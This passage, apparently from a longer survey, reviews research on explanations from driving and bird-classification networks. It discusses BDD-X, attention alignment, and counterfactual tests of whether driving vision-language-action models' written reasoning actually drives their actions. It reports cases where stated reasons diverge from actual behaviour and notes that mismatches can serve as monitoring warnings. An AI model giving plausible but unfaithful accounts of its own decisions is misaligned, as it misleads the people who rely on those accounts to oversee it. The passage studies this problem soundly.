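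Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, then froze its weights and trained the generator. If they had trained both together, the controller could have reduced the alignment penalty by shifting its attention towards whatever people like to mention, and the maps would have agreed for the wrong reason. With the controller frozen, only the generator can adjust to make the maps agree. The sentences also cannot affect the driving, so they are explanations after the fact in all three versions.

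Alignment applies to where the generator attends within a frame, but not to which frames it weights most. The controller makes a new prediction at every step, so it has no counterpart to the generator's weights over time, β. A sentence about a stop might therefore draw mostly on frames from after the braking began.

### Reasons from imagined driving instructors

To train the generator, Kim and colleagues collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X) dataset, which later driving models have also used. It consists of 6,984 videos from cameras behind the windscreens of cars with human drivers. The videos last about 40 seconds each and total more than 77 hours, mostly of city driving, by day and night and in varied weather. Annotators marked 26,228 actions, just under four per video, and gave each a start time, an end time, a description and a reason.

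The annotators were Mechanical Turk workers who knew the US rules of the road. They watched a video, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and entered what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. Some of their explanations are quite specific, such as that the car pulls left to avoid a large pothole on the right, or that it stops behind a truck because it is waiting for a car in the opposite lane to pass.

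The annotators inferred these reasons from camera footage, without access to the drivers' thoughts. The controller is a network that learned to imitate the drivers' acceleration and steering, and it may brake in response to different evidence than the drivers did. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes this as a problem for the whole field. Almost all driving datasets lack records of the vehicle's intermediate operations, so explanation models learn from people's attempts to rationalise its behaviour. The survey recommends recording data from intermediate steps such as planning.

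Kim and colleagues measured agreement between annotators by having two workers annotate each of 998 videos. When both workers marked roughly the same stretch of time, their reasons scored 97.49 on CIDEr when compared with each other, while randomly paired reasons scored 28.39. (The paper multiplies these scores by 100, and they can exceed 100.) Different observers therefore tend to give similar reasons for the same piece of driving.

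Another comparison shows how much of a reason one can guess from the action alone. In 165 clips, both workers wrote identical descriptions, such as "the car slows down". Their reasons for these clips scored 200.72 when compared with each other. When Kim and colleagues replaced one reason with one from a different video with the same description, the score was still 136.72, about two-thirds as high. Cars mostly slow down for a few common causes, so a generator that receives the controller's predicted acceleration can often write an acceptable reason using little information from the image.

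### What alignment added to the scores

The table gives scores for the generated reasons, measured against the annotators' reasons. It includes the strongly and weakly aligned versions, with and without the setting that makes the controller's map sparse.

| Version | λ_c | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 0 | 12.04 | 61.99 |
| Strong alignment | 0 | 12.08 | 62.24 |
| Strong alignment | 100 | 12.23 | 66.09 |
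| Weak alignment | 0 | 12.14 | 64.19 |
| Weak alignment | 100 | 12.24 | 69.52 |

The best weakly aligned system had a CIDEr score of 69.52 and the best strongly aligned system scored 66.09, compared with 61.99 for the unaligned version. Kim and colleagues conclude that tying the sentences to the controller's internal state makes them match the reasons people give more closely.

Both of the best aligned systems used a sparse controller map and the unaligned one did not, so the comparison is not quite even. With λ_c at 0 for all three, weak alignment leads the unaligned version by 2.2 points and strong alignment by only 0.25. The paper has no result for an unaligned generator with the sparse controller. Such a generator would not use the controller's map, but sparseness could still affect it, because it would receive the controller's outputs and Kim and colleagues trained the controller's image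 network from scratch along with the rest. Most of the 7.5-point lead therefore appears only when alignment and sparseness are combined, and the experiment cannot fully separate their contributions.

Kim and colleagues also tested S2VT, an earlier video captioning system, with their own image network but without the controller's outputs. Its reasons scored 53.35, which is 8.6 points below the unaligned version. The two systems differ in several ways, but information about the controller's outputs may improve the score as much as information about where it attended.

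The score also compares the generated sentences, which are supposed to explain what the controller did, with reference sentences that explain what the human driver did. With λ_c at 100, the controller's acceleration differed from the driver's by an average of 2.68 metres per second squared, a change in speed of nearly 10 kilometres per hour every second. If the driver braked at a red light and the controller predicted steady driving, a sentence about slowing for the red light would get a high score even though the controller did not brake.

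The gain in CIDEr may well be real. The controller learned from human driving, so its attention should fall on things that matter to drivers, which are also the things observers mention. Pointing the generator at the same places would help it find them. This would be good evidence that the controller attends to sensible parts of the road, but not that the sentences report how the controller used them.

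### A lead of five clips

Kim and colleagues also had three human judges rate each reason in a random sample of 250 clips, on a scale from "correct and specific" to "major error". A reason counted as correct if at least two judges put it in one of the top two categories.

| Version | Reasons judged correct | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Weak alignment | 66.0% | 165 |
| Unaligned | 64.0% | 160 |
| Strong alignment | 62.4% | 156 |

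Kim and colleagues say that the first place of weak alignment supports their automatic scores. Its lead over the unaligned version, however, is five clips out of 250. The standard error of a percentage, a measure of how far it is likely to vary by chance from one sample to another, is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 250) ≈ 0.03

for weak alignment, or three percentage points, and almost the same for the other two versions. A difference of two points is well within that range.

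All three versions were rated on the same clips, which can make a comparison more precise than the separate standard errors suggest. But even the most favourable case would be weak evidence. If the weakly aligned and unaligned versions had differed on only five clips, and weak alignment had won all five, a result that one-sided, in either direction, would still occur by chance one time in sixteen. The ratings are compatible with a small benefit from alignment, no effect, or a small loss.

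Strong alignment came last, four clips behind the version with no alignment. That gap is just as likely to be chance, but Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where something important could be, such as a spot where a stop sign might stand, and that having to use exactly the same features may confuse the generator. The trees and bushes raised the same problem. If they are right, the generator writes less convincing sentences because it is tied so closely to the controller, and a developer who chose between systems by human ratings would reject the most closely tied one.

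All three versions were much better at describing the action than at giving a reason for it. Judges accepted more than 90% of the descriptions from each.

### When the annotator and the controller disagree

In one of the paper's example clips, a car drives steadily in moving traffic. The weakly aligned version attributes this to traffic moving freely, while the unaligned version wrongly says the car is slowing down for a stop sign.

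In another clip, the car is slowing down. The controller's attention map highlights the vehicle in front, and both aligned versions mention it. The weakly aligned version includes the explanation "because the car in front is moving slowly". The unaligned version's map does not cover that vehicle, and its sentence describes the car as turning right. Kim and colleagues use this clip to show that an unaligned generator may attend to different things than the controller does.

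The human annotator, however, seems to have written that the car was slowing down to prepare for a turn, so the unaligned sentence was better by the standard of the automatic scores. The aligned sentences were better by the standard of introspection, because they mention something that the controller attended to. This case is the best evidence in the paper that alignment can change what a sentence is about. To learn which sentence was true of the controller, one would have to remove the vehicle in front from the video and see whether the controller still slowed down.

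Kim and Canny had developed causal filtering, a test of this sort, but Kim and colleagues did not apply it to the new controller. Both kinds of alignment use the raw attention map, including any patches that have no effect on the driving. Such patches were the majority in the 2017 networks. The share may differ in the 2018 controller, which has sparser maps and combines the regions differently, but nobody measured it. The paper acknowledges that unfiltered regions may have no causal effect, whereas regions that survive filtering "necessarily *do*", and leaves filtering to future work.

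This weakens the central claim of introspection, that the sentences reflect causes. The method ties the sentence to places that could have had a causal effect, but it lacks the step that would have identified which ones did.

### A red light and a pedestrian

Filtering would not always have been enough. The system reduces each frame to 90 by 160 pixels and divides it into 240 regions, so if a pedestrian is walking beneath a red light at a crossing some distance ahead, the light and the pedestrian may well share a region. Even if they do not, the filters of a convolutional network overlap, so the features of one region also depend on the pixels around it.

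Suppose the features of the shared region include a 1 for "red light" and a 1 for "pedestrian". Take two controllers that have identical attention maps and differ only in their later layers:

braking of controller A = 1 × light + 0 × pedestrian

braking of controller B = 0 × light + 1 × pedestrian

Both controllers give the region most of their attention and brake equally hard. A strongly aligned generator receives the same weighted features and the same acceleration from either one, so it writes the same sentence. If the sentence is "The car stops because the light is red", it is true of controller A and false of controller B, even though the generator's attention map matches the controller's perfectly in both cases.

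Kim and colleagues train a generator for one particular controller, but that training would not teach the generator that controller B ignores lights, even if it included scenes where A and B behave differently. For example, controller B would drive through a red light at an empty crossing. Its generator would still be trained to imitate the same sentences as controller A's, because those sentences come from people who watched human drivers stop at lights.

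Which of the two reasons the generator gives would then depend heavily on what annotators usually write. In BDD-X's reasons, forms of "light" occur 6,116 times and forms of "pedestrian" 649 times. When the input doesn't clearly favor either reason, the generator would probably mention the light, regardless of what the controller used.

The attention map cannot show whether the controller braked for the light or the pedestrian, and masking the whole patch would remove both. To find out, one has to remove each separately. If the controller stops braking when the pedestrian disappears but not when the light does, it was responding to the pedestrian. If it stops braking only when both are gone, each was enough by itself, and a sentence that names one of them leaves out part of the cause. This test is harder to carry out than masking a region because someone has to erase a pedestrian from a video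 without leaving a trace that affects the controller.

Researchers have begun to run such tests on newer driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object identified in the written reasoning, then measures how the reasoning and the planned path change. These tests are needed because, according to an observation cited in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), small changes to the image can alter the actions of one such model, Alpamayo-R1, and even cause a collision, while its stated reasons stay the same.

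Kim's doctoral thesis, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, describes another limitation of the steering network and the system that explains it in sentences. Both reduce the network's reasoning to its dependence on something visible in one particular situation. Kim considers this brittle and potentially unsafe when the situation does not match the training data. In the later chapters, people therefore give the controller advice in natural language.

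## Language that feeds into the driving decision

The 2018 explanation generator wrote its sentence after the controller made its prediction, so the sentence could not affect the driving. In two later papers, Jinkyu Kim, John Canny and their co-authors fed sentences into the controller. People supplied these sentences in the first paper, while the system wrote its own in the second.

### Advice from a person

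The controller in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars* learned what to attend to by imitating drivers. A network trained this way attends to whatever helps it predict the driver's next action. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) observed that their networks paid too little attention to pedestrians, because stop lights and intersections are better predictors of what the driver will do. With researchers at the Honda Research Institute, they tried to supply the missing knowledge in words.

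The controller accepts advice about what to do, such as "drive slow in a school zone", and about where to look, such as "there is a pedestrian crossing". Kim and colleagues use the term "advice" rather than "command" because a passenger may not be watching the road closely enough to be in charge.

An LSTM, the advice encoder, turns the sentence into a list of numbers, u, with one number for each visual feature. The network weights the features x_i of each image region by attention, as before, and then multiplies them by u:

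c_i = α_i x_i ⊙ u

Each number in u multiplies the matching image feature, so a large number makes that feature count for more across the whole image. The controller predicts speed and steering angle from these products and its memory of earlier frames. PJ-X had used the same kind of multiplication to combine a question with a picture.

Advice will often be missing, so Kim and colleagues also trained the controller on copies of the data with a "no advice" marker in place of the sentence. For advice about where to look, they added a loss that penalizes differences between the controller's attention maps with and without advice, using the same divergence that had aligned the generator's map with the controller's in 2018. This loss trains the controller to attend to the same regions without advice as it does with advice, which Kim and colleagues call internalizing the advice.

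### What the advice improved

The training data came from the Honda Research Institute-Advice Dataset (HAD), which has 5,675 clips of about 20 seconds each, more than 32 hours in all, mostly of city driving near San Francisco. Annotators took the role of a driving instructor and wrote 25,549 descriptions of what the driver did and 20,080 of what the driver should pay attention to. Kim and colleagues then reworded the descriptions of actions as instructions, so "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" became "Go straight and stop at an intersection".

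An instruction of this kind describes what the driver in the clip went on to do. The test measures how closely the controller matches that driver, so the controller receives part of the answer as input. The table gives median errors.

| Advice in training | Advice in the test | Speed error (km/h) | Steering error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 3.98 | 3.92 |
| what to do | what to do | 4.25 | 3.53 |
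| where to look | where to look | 3.28 | 3.78 |
| where to look | none | 3.55 | 4.01 |
| where to look, with the added loss | none | 3.36 | 3.96 |

When advice was available, all of Kim and colleagues' advisable models predicted steering better than the models without advice. Advice about where to look also reduced the median speed error by 18%, but advice about what to do increased it. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's statement that all the advisable models predicted the controls better.

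Most of that reduction remained when the controller drove without advice. With the added loss, the speed error was 3.36 km/h without advice, close to the 3.28 km/h with it. The sentences seem to have helped mainly during training, and much less while the network was driving. Steering without advice was slightly worse than in the network that had never received any.

The only evidence about pedestrians comes from selected attention maps, in which the advised controller puts more weight on people at crossings. Every sentence in the tests was also true of its clip, so the tests do not show how far the controller follows advice that the image does not support. A warning about a pedestrian when the road was empty would have tested this.

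### A reason first, then the action

The 2019 controller needed a person to supply the advice. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) built a system that writes its own advice, such as "I see a pedestrian crossing, so I stop". An observation generator first summarizes the scene in a sentence, such as "the road is wet". A second language network turns this into an action command, such as "slow down". The controller then predicts the car's speed and its path over the next three seconds.

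The sentences came from BDD-X, a collection of driving videos in which observers described each action and gave a reason for it. In 2018 the generator wrote the action and then the reason. In 2020 the observation generator learned from the observers' reasons, and the network that writes commands learned from their descriptions of actions. The network learned which actions observers tended to pair with which reasons in particular clips. Kim and colleagues describe this as learning rules from human advice, although nobody had written general rules for the dataset.

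Language reaches the controller by one route. An LSTM encodes the action command as 256 numbers, u, and the network multiplies the features y_i of each image region by them:

z_i = y_i ⊙ u

Attention then weights the regions, and the controller predicts the path from the weighted features and the car's current speed. The observation (the stated reason) is not an input to the controller and can affect the driving only by changing the command (the stated action). If "the light is red" and "a pedestrian is crossing" both produce the command "stop", swapping one for the other does not change the path.

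The design allows the command to affect the path but does not guarantee that it will. Suppose the image features are 2 for a red light and 2 for an open lane. If u is (1, 0) for "stop" and (0, 1) for "drive", the controller receives only the red-light feature for "stop" and only the open-lane feature for "drive". If training instead produces (1, 1) for every command, the controller always receives (2, 2) and the words make no difference. Only an experiment can show where the trained network falls between these extremes.

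### Results on the road and in simulation

Kim and colleagues started with a controller that receives one of four navigation commands, such as turning or merging. They measured the median distance, in metres, between the predicted path and the one the human driver took.

| System | Without current speed | With current speed |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation commands only | 2.28 | 1.35 |
| With observations and action commands in words | 2.14 | 0.81 |
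| With a visual encoder that separates objects as well | 1.93 | 0.65 |

Adding language reduced the error by 0.14 metres when the controller did not have speed as an input and by 0.54 metres when it did. Kim and colleagues suggest that training the observation generator to mention traffic lights and pedestrians helps the controller, because the two share visual features and the training encourages those features to represent such objects. This benefit would not depend on the command. The paper does not test the trained full system with the command changed or removed, which would be needed to separate this benefit from the effect of the words.

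The observations matched the observers' reasons more closely than the 2018 explanations had, with a CIDEr score of 98.2 against 69.5. The 2017 network had attended most to buildings, road and sky, whereas the new one attended most to the road, visible parts of the car itself, such as the bonnet, and pedestrian areas. "Pedestrian area" means a type of ground, however, and people are not among the 20 categories with the most attention. Attention totals favour large regions, so they don't show whether the network still neglected pedestrians.

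A test in CARLA, a driving simulator, comes closer to showing that language affects the action. The car failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. When Kim and colleagues supplied the observation themselves, "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", the failure rate fell. The scenario was otherwise the same, so the words evidently had some effect on the driving. But the supplied sentences were true and called for the safe action, so the test does not show whether "the light is red" would also stop the car at a green light. It also does not show how much the car's own sentences contribute when it drives well. The supplemental material describes another scenario, with a jaywalker, but the main paper gives no result for it.

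Kim and colleagues also asked 20 people recruited online to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Ten saw only the car's behaviour. The other ten saw it with attention maps and sentences, and then saw how the car behaved before and after someone gave it advice. Explanations raised trust slightly and advice raised it more. This is weak evidence because the groups were small and the people who saw the advice had just watched the system fail and then succeed. The questionnaire also asked why the system had failed, which could have tested understanding, but the paper reports only the ratings of trust and improvement.

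### How to tell whether the words matter

A sentence can come before an action without causing it. If a network generates "the light is red, so I stop" and then stops, the image of the light may have produced both the sentence and the stop through separate paths. Comparing the two outputs will not show whether the sentence caused the stop, because they agree in either case.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) measured how disturbing the camera images affected Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 driving model that writes a reason before it plans a path. When the stated reason changed, the path moved by 21.82 metres on average, compared with 4.13 metres when the reason stayed the same. The changed reason may have caused the larger shift, but a severe disturbance could also have changed the reason and the path independently.

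A better test is to replace the sentence, keep the image the same and have the model plan again. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict version. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", a faithful model must turn right, and the image must not be able to restore the original plan by another route. The 2020 controller could not guarantee this, because its image features still contribute directly to the path.

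In a milder version, the path only has to move in the direction the new words indicate. Such a test needs controls, because a network may react to any unfamiliar text. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should have little effect, and scrambling its words should remove the effect of its meaning.

### Driving models that write before they act

The newer systems are vision-language-action models, built on large language models that accept images. Most write their reasoning as text, though the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also covers models whose intermediate steps are pictures or lists of numbers.

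In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with different inputs removed. The text inputs describe the car's motion, recent positions and route. The table gives planning scores out of 100 over three seconds.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and written reasoning | 92.56 |
| The same model, with its stated decision replaced by an incompatible one | 92.39 |
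| No written reasoning | 92.58 |
| No written reasoning and no images | 92.92 |
| Images and written reasoning, but no text inputs | 54.56 |

Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the plan comes mostly from the text inputs. In another test, they mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement. The plan changed direction, but in every output they inspected, the reasoning still supported the original direction. These results are strong evidence about the models they trained, but the benchmark requires little reasoning if a model with no camera can score 92.92. Access to the current speed had also helped the 2020 controller far more than language did.

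Other researchers have changed the text in models that were already trained. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes tests on four such models, using paraphrases as the control and comparing the effects with those of blanking the camera images. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on its meaning. Changes of meaning in those two models had on average about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16%.

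The same researchers checked whether the models' unedited words matched their paths. On one dataset, AutoVLA ended up on the side it had named in 187 of 202 scenes, even though its words had little influence on its path. Alpamayo-1.5's words had more influence, but it ended up on the side it had named in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. A high rate of agreement is therefore no evidence that the words cause the action.

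The figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may exaggerate the mismatch, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend will still end up to the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people compare 150 of the model's reasons with its paths, taking the road into account. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the images did not support. Of the other 100, 74 matched the path.

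In simulation, Alpamayo-1.5's words have a larger effect on its driving. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's reasoning on an empty road with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than it otherwise would have. Text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres, while reinserting the model's own words in the same way made no clear difference. Nguyen and colleagues call these effects upper bounds, because the model was trained on real footage and the simulator's unfamiliar images probably weakened the influence of vision.

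ORION's stated intentions matched its actions more often than Alpamayo-1.5's did, but not because of what the words meant. One braking explanation shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating only the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. Without the scrambled text as a control, the first result would have suggested that the car was following its reasoning.

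The findings for Alpamayo-1.5 are not entirely consistent. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave it contradictory reasons in one scene, and its path did not change even when they masked other inputs. One scene is weaker evidence than the larger experiments, but it suggests that how much the reasons affect the path depends on the situation. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between correctly answering questions about causes in a scene and accurately predicting the path (r = −0.1).

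Editing the image instead tests whether the stated reason depends on the scene. The four-model study erased the object that a model had cited, and the three models tested this way stopped citing it. However, the new path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its text from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left, but its path stayed about the same.

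### Training words and actions to agree

Developers have tried to close this gap during training. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward for agreement between reasoning and action, alongside rewards for the quality of each. *WorkDrive* (2026), which presents a model for roadworks, reports that imitating examples teaches a model the form of the reasoning but cannot make the path match the stated intention. Its training therefore rewards a match between the declared manoeuvre and the direction in which the path curves.

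A reward like this can make the words match the path without making the path depend on the words, since a model can learn to describe a path it would have taken anyway. Foutter and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which trains a second network to check each step from the image through the reasoning to the path. Their method made 61.4% of outputs fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only on path accuracy, but the average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

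They also used an image editor to add hazards, such as fires and fallen cyclists, to 66 scenes. Their model's reasoning and path were both appropriate 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five successes against three, too small a difference to show that consistency training makes a car safer.

Among the 100 reliable reasons that Yu and colleagues examined, 27% of the paths that did not match the stated reason were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. A monitor could therefore treat a mismatch as a warning whether or not the words caused the path, although it would miss unsafe paths that matched their stated reasons.

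### BDD-X today

Researchers still use BDD-X to train and test systems that describe driving. *X-Blocks* (2026) analyzes the wording of 16,392 BDD-X explanations and describes the dataset as a benchmark for explaining and predicting a vehicle's actions. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) uses BDD-X for captioning, which is close to what the dataset's annotators did.

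One of the more demanding newer uses of BDD-X is evaluating the quality of causal explanations, which *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) recommends. The dataset can show whether a model gives the reason an observer would give for a human driver's action. It has no clips with a red light or pedestrian removed, and no record of what the driver would have done in that case. In their comparison of driving benchmarks, Chembu and colleagues say BDD-X covers only questions of association, which are about what tends to occur together, not what would happen if something changed.

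## Were the justifications faithful?

Most of the evidence in the Berkeley papers concerns how good the sentences seem to people, but a sentence can seem good without accurately describing the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions, and whose output is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The Berkeley systems of 2016 to 2018 closely match this example, although the bird generator learned from descriptions rather than explanations.

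Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason. If the judge believes the reason shows how the program reached its prediction, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it can affect a legal decision.

### One grebe, two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph of a bird on a lake "western grebe". The first relies on the bird's red eye and the second on the water behind it. Faithful explanations would mention the eye for the first classifier and the water for the second.

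In the simplest case, the classifiers share two features, each with a value of 1 for this photograph, and differ only in the weights of the final layer:

grebe score of the eye classifier = 3 × eye + 0 × water

grebe score of the water classifier = 0 × eye + 3 × water

Both scores are 3. The 2016 bird generator receives the features and the label, which are the same in both cases, but not the classifier's weights. The probability it gives any particular sentence is therefore the same whichever classifier made the decision.

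Real classifiers would probably differ in their features too. The water classifier's features might contain too little information about eyes for a generator trained on them to detect a red one. But the generator would still learn from the sentences people wrote about grebes and receive the class vector, which summarises how people describe the species. It could learn to write "red eye" for any bird labelled "western grebe", and the reward for identifying the species would encourage this. A sentence about the water would match the training text less well, because the writers had been asked to describe birds.

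The phrase-critic, which Hendricks and colleagues added in 2018 to check sentences against the photograph, would not distinguish between the two classifiers either. Its candidate sentences all explain the same decision about the same photograph, so they cannot differ because of how the classifier decided. If the red eye is visible, the critic will score "red eye" highly for both classifiers, which makes the water classifier's explanation more convincing but no more faithful.

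PJ-X, the system that answers questions about pictures and justifies the answers, has a similar gap, because its explanation generator does not receive the answering network's attention. Two answering networks that gave the same answer and differed only in their attention would get the same explanation. For the activity pictures, Park and colleagues trained the answering and explaining parts together, so the human reasons may also have influenced which features the classifier learned. That could have brought the classifier's evidence closer to what people mention, but the training did not require it.

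Only the 2018 driving system is trained in a way that accounts for where the decision-making network attends. A strongly aligned version for birds would give the generator mostly eye features from one classifier and mostly water features from the other, but the human sentences would be the same for both. A generator that received water features and the label "western grebe" could still lower its training loss by writing "red eye". Alignment limits the visual evidence the generator receives, but the generator still learns its wording from the annotators.

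The eye and water classifiers would disagree about a grebe standing on grass. Many tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. By that standard, the disagreement means the two classifiers reason differently. But if every grebe in the test set is on water, their accuracy scores will not show the difference.

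### The case against assuming faithfulness

The thought experiment supports a more general argument:

1. A faithful explanation depends on what caused the decision. If the classifier had relied on the water and not the eye, the explanation would have been different.
2. The Berkeley generators learned to match text that people had written and, in the bird system, to make the species identifiable from the sentence.
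3. The evaluations did not change the decision-making network, or the evidence it used, to see whether the explanation changed accordingly.
4. The papers therefore do not show that the explanations were faithful.

The explanations a method produces must depend on the model, even though a single sentence can be true of a model without depending on it. For example, a program that always prints "because it has a red eye" describes the eye classifier correctly, but only by luck, so a user would have no reason to rely on it for the next classifier.

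The second premise needs qualifying for two systems. The phrase-critic learned to tell true sentences from false ones, and training penalized the driving generator for attending to different regions than the controller. Neither method measured what had affected the output.

Some experiments came close to contradicting the third premise. Label swapping changed the label the bird generator received, but not the classifier or its evidence. Kim and Canny's causal filtering removed evidence, but from a steering network with no explanation generator. In the 2020 driving simulation, the researchers changed the words and watched the car. This tested whether language affected the driving, not whether an explanation changed when its cause changed.

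Under Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines, the evidence in the papers cannot establish faithfulness. The guidelines rule out people's ratings of explanations, because someone who does not know how the model works can judge only plausibility. They also rule out evaluations that depend on the correct answers, because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Park and colleagues compared generated reasons with human ones only in cases that PJ-X had answered correctly.

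Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users' performance is not evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlighting would not show what the model had used. The guessing test for PJ-X has the same weakness, and PJ-X's explanations could also give away the answer.

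The Berkeley papers came before these guidelines, so it would be unfair to criticise the researchers for not following them. But by 2017 some of them had a way to test what affected a network's output, called causal filtering.

The argument does not show that the explanations were false. The bird classifier identified most photographs correctly, and since many of the 200 species live in similar places, it must have relied considerably on the birds' own features and not just the backgrounds. The generator learned to mention features that distinguish species, so some of its sentences were probably true of the classifier. However, nobody measured how many, and a user cannot tell which ones.

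Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Such a measurement would have been useful for the bird explanations. It might have shown, for example, that they named a feature the classifier had used for 70% of woodpeckers but only 30% of grebes.

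### Shared features, shared attention and modest claims

The bird system's generator uses the classifier's own features, so it has more access to the classifier than a human observer would. But those features show only what information the classifier had, not how much each part of it affected its decision.

In the 2016 paper, Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the generator might be improved by using visual features that help to explain a classification as extra inputs. Other researchers had developed methods for finding such features. If the features had been selected by their effect on the classifier's score, the generator for the water classifier would have received a signal that the water mattered. To put this into words, it would also have needed training sentences that treated water as a reason.

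The driving system has a better claim to faithfulness, because its aligned generators use or imitate the controller's attention map. Kim and colleagues rightly say that if the controller accelerates because it has detected a green light, the explanation must mention the light. Alignment makes this more likely by directing the generator to the same part of the scene. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a model is interpretable because of its design, and they cite attention as a mechanism whose interpretability later research called into question.

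Kim and colleagues did not test whether their requirement was met. They take the higher automatic scores as a sign that alignment makes explanations more plausible to people, but the ratings of 250 clips do not clearly show even that. If the controller had braked for a strange reason, a faithful explanation would have scored badly in both evaluations.

Most of the researchers never claimed that their explanations were faithful. Their papers offered justifications or rationalizations, so a lack of faithfulness would not mean that the work had failed to meet its goals.

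Hendricks and colleagues also appealed to users' trust. In 2016, they wrote that people are more likely to trust a system that can justify its predictions, citing a 1981 study of physicians' attitudes to computer advice. They concluded that convincing explanations could be a key advance for the adoption of sophisticated AI systems. In the phrase-critic paper, Hendricks and colleagues began with the need to "interpret and monitor" neural networks and argued that evidence located in the image makes an explanation more trustworthy.

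Whether such trust is reasonable depends on what the user does with the explanation. A birdwatcher who reads about the red eye and finds it in the photograph has good grounds for accepting the label, even if the classifier relied on the water. But if, because of this explanation, the birdwatcher lets the classifier sort the next thousand photographs unchecked, its reliance on the water will cause mistakes that the explanations gave no reason to expect. People who adopt an AI system usually rely on it in cases that nobody checks, so the disclaimers do not fully answer the objection.

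Other researchers did not always preserve the distinction between justification and introspection when they described the work. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, cite the bird, PJ-X and driving papers as examples of "models that explain themselves in human language". Hase and colleagues, by contrast, say that the 2016 bird system explains the image's label and not the classifier's output. That is accurate for training, which used the correct species, but in use the generator receives the species the classifier predicted.

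The table gives a verdict for each system.

| System | Connection between decision and explanation | Verdict on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bird explanations (2016) | The generator receives the classifier's features and predicted species | Not claimed, and no test of it |
| Phrase-critic (2018) | As in 2016, with a check against the photograph | Explanations truer of the bird, with no evidence that they are truer of the classifier |
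| "Why not another species" (2018) | The program looks for a typical feature of a rival species that the bird lacks | Disclaimed, and no test of whether the feature would change the decision |
| PJ-X (2018) | The generator receives the answer and shared features, but computes its own attention | Explanations follow the answer, with no evidence that they follow its cause |
| Driving explanations (2018) | The aligned generators use or imitate the controller's attention | Claimed and partly built into the design, but unproven |
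| Driving with written observations (2020) | The written command modifies the controller's image features | Some evidence that words affect the driving, but little about the system's own stated reasons |

### Looking for contradictions

Researchers have since developed several tests of whether written explanations reflect a model's behaviour. Most of the early ones used text, because a word is easier to change than part of a photograph. A common task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The e-SNLI dataset adds a human explanation to each correct answer.

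Camburu and colleagues searched for contradictions among the explanations given by a model trained on e-SNLI. They built a second network that works in reverse, generating a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. For each of the model's explanations, a program created contradictory versions, for example by deleting the word "not". The reverse network then generated a hypothesis that might lead the model to give the contradictory explanation, and the program tested it on the model.

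In one case the premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. The model explained one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside".

The search started from 9,824 test examples and found 540 different pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the pairs by hand and judged 82% of the generated hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 valid pairs, or 4.5% of the test examples. They had also tried three times to find contradictions by hand, without success.

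A contradiction between explanations shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a system that answers two questions about the same picture, and explains one answer by saying that there is a dog and the other by saying that there is no dog. The system may have detected the dog when processing one question but not the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in how the system reached its answers.

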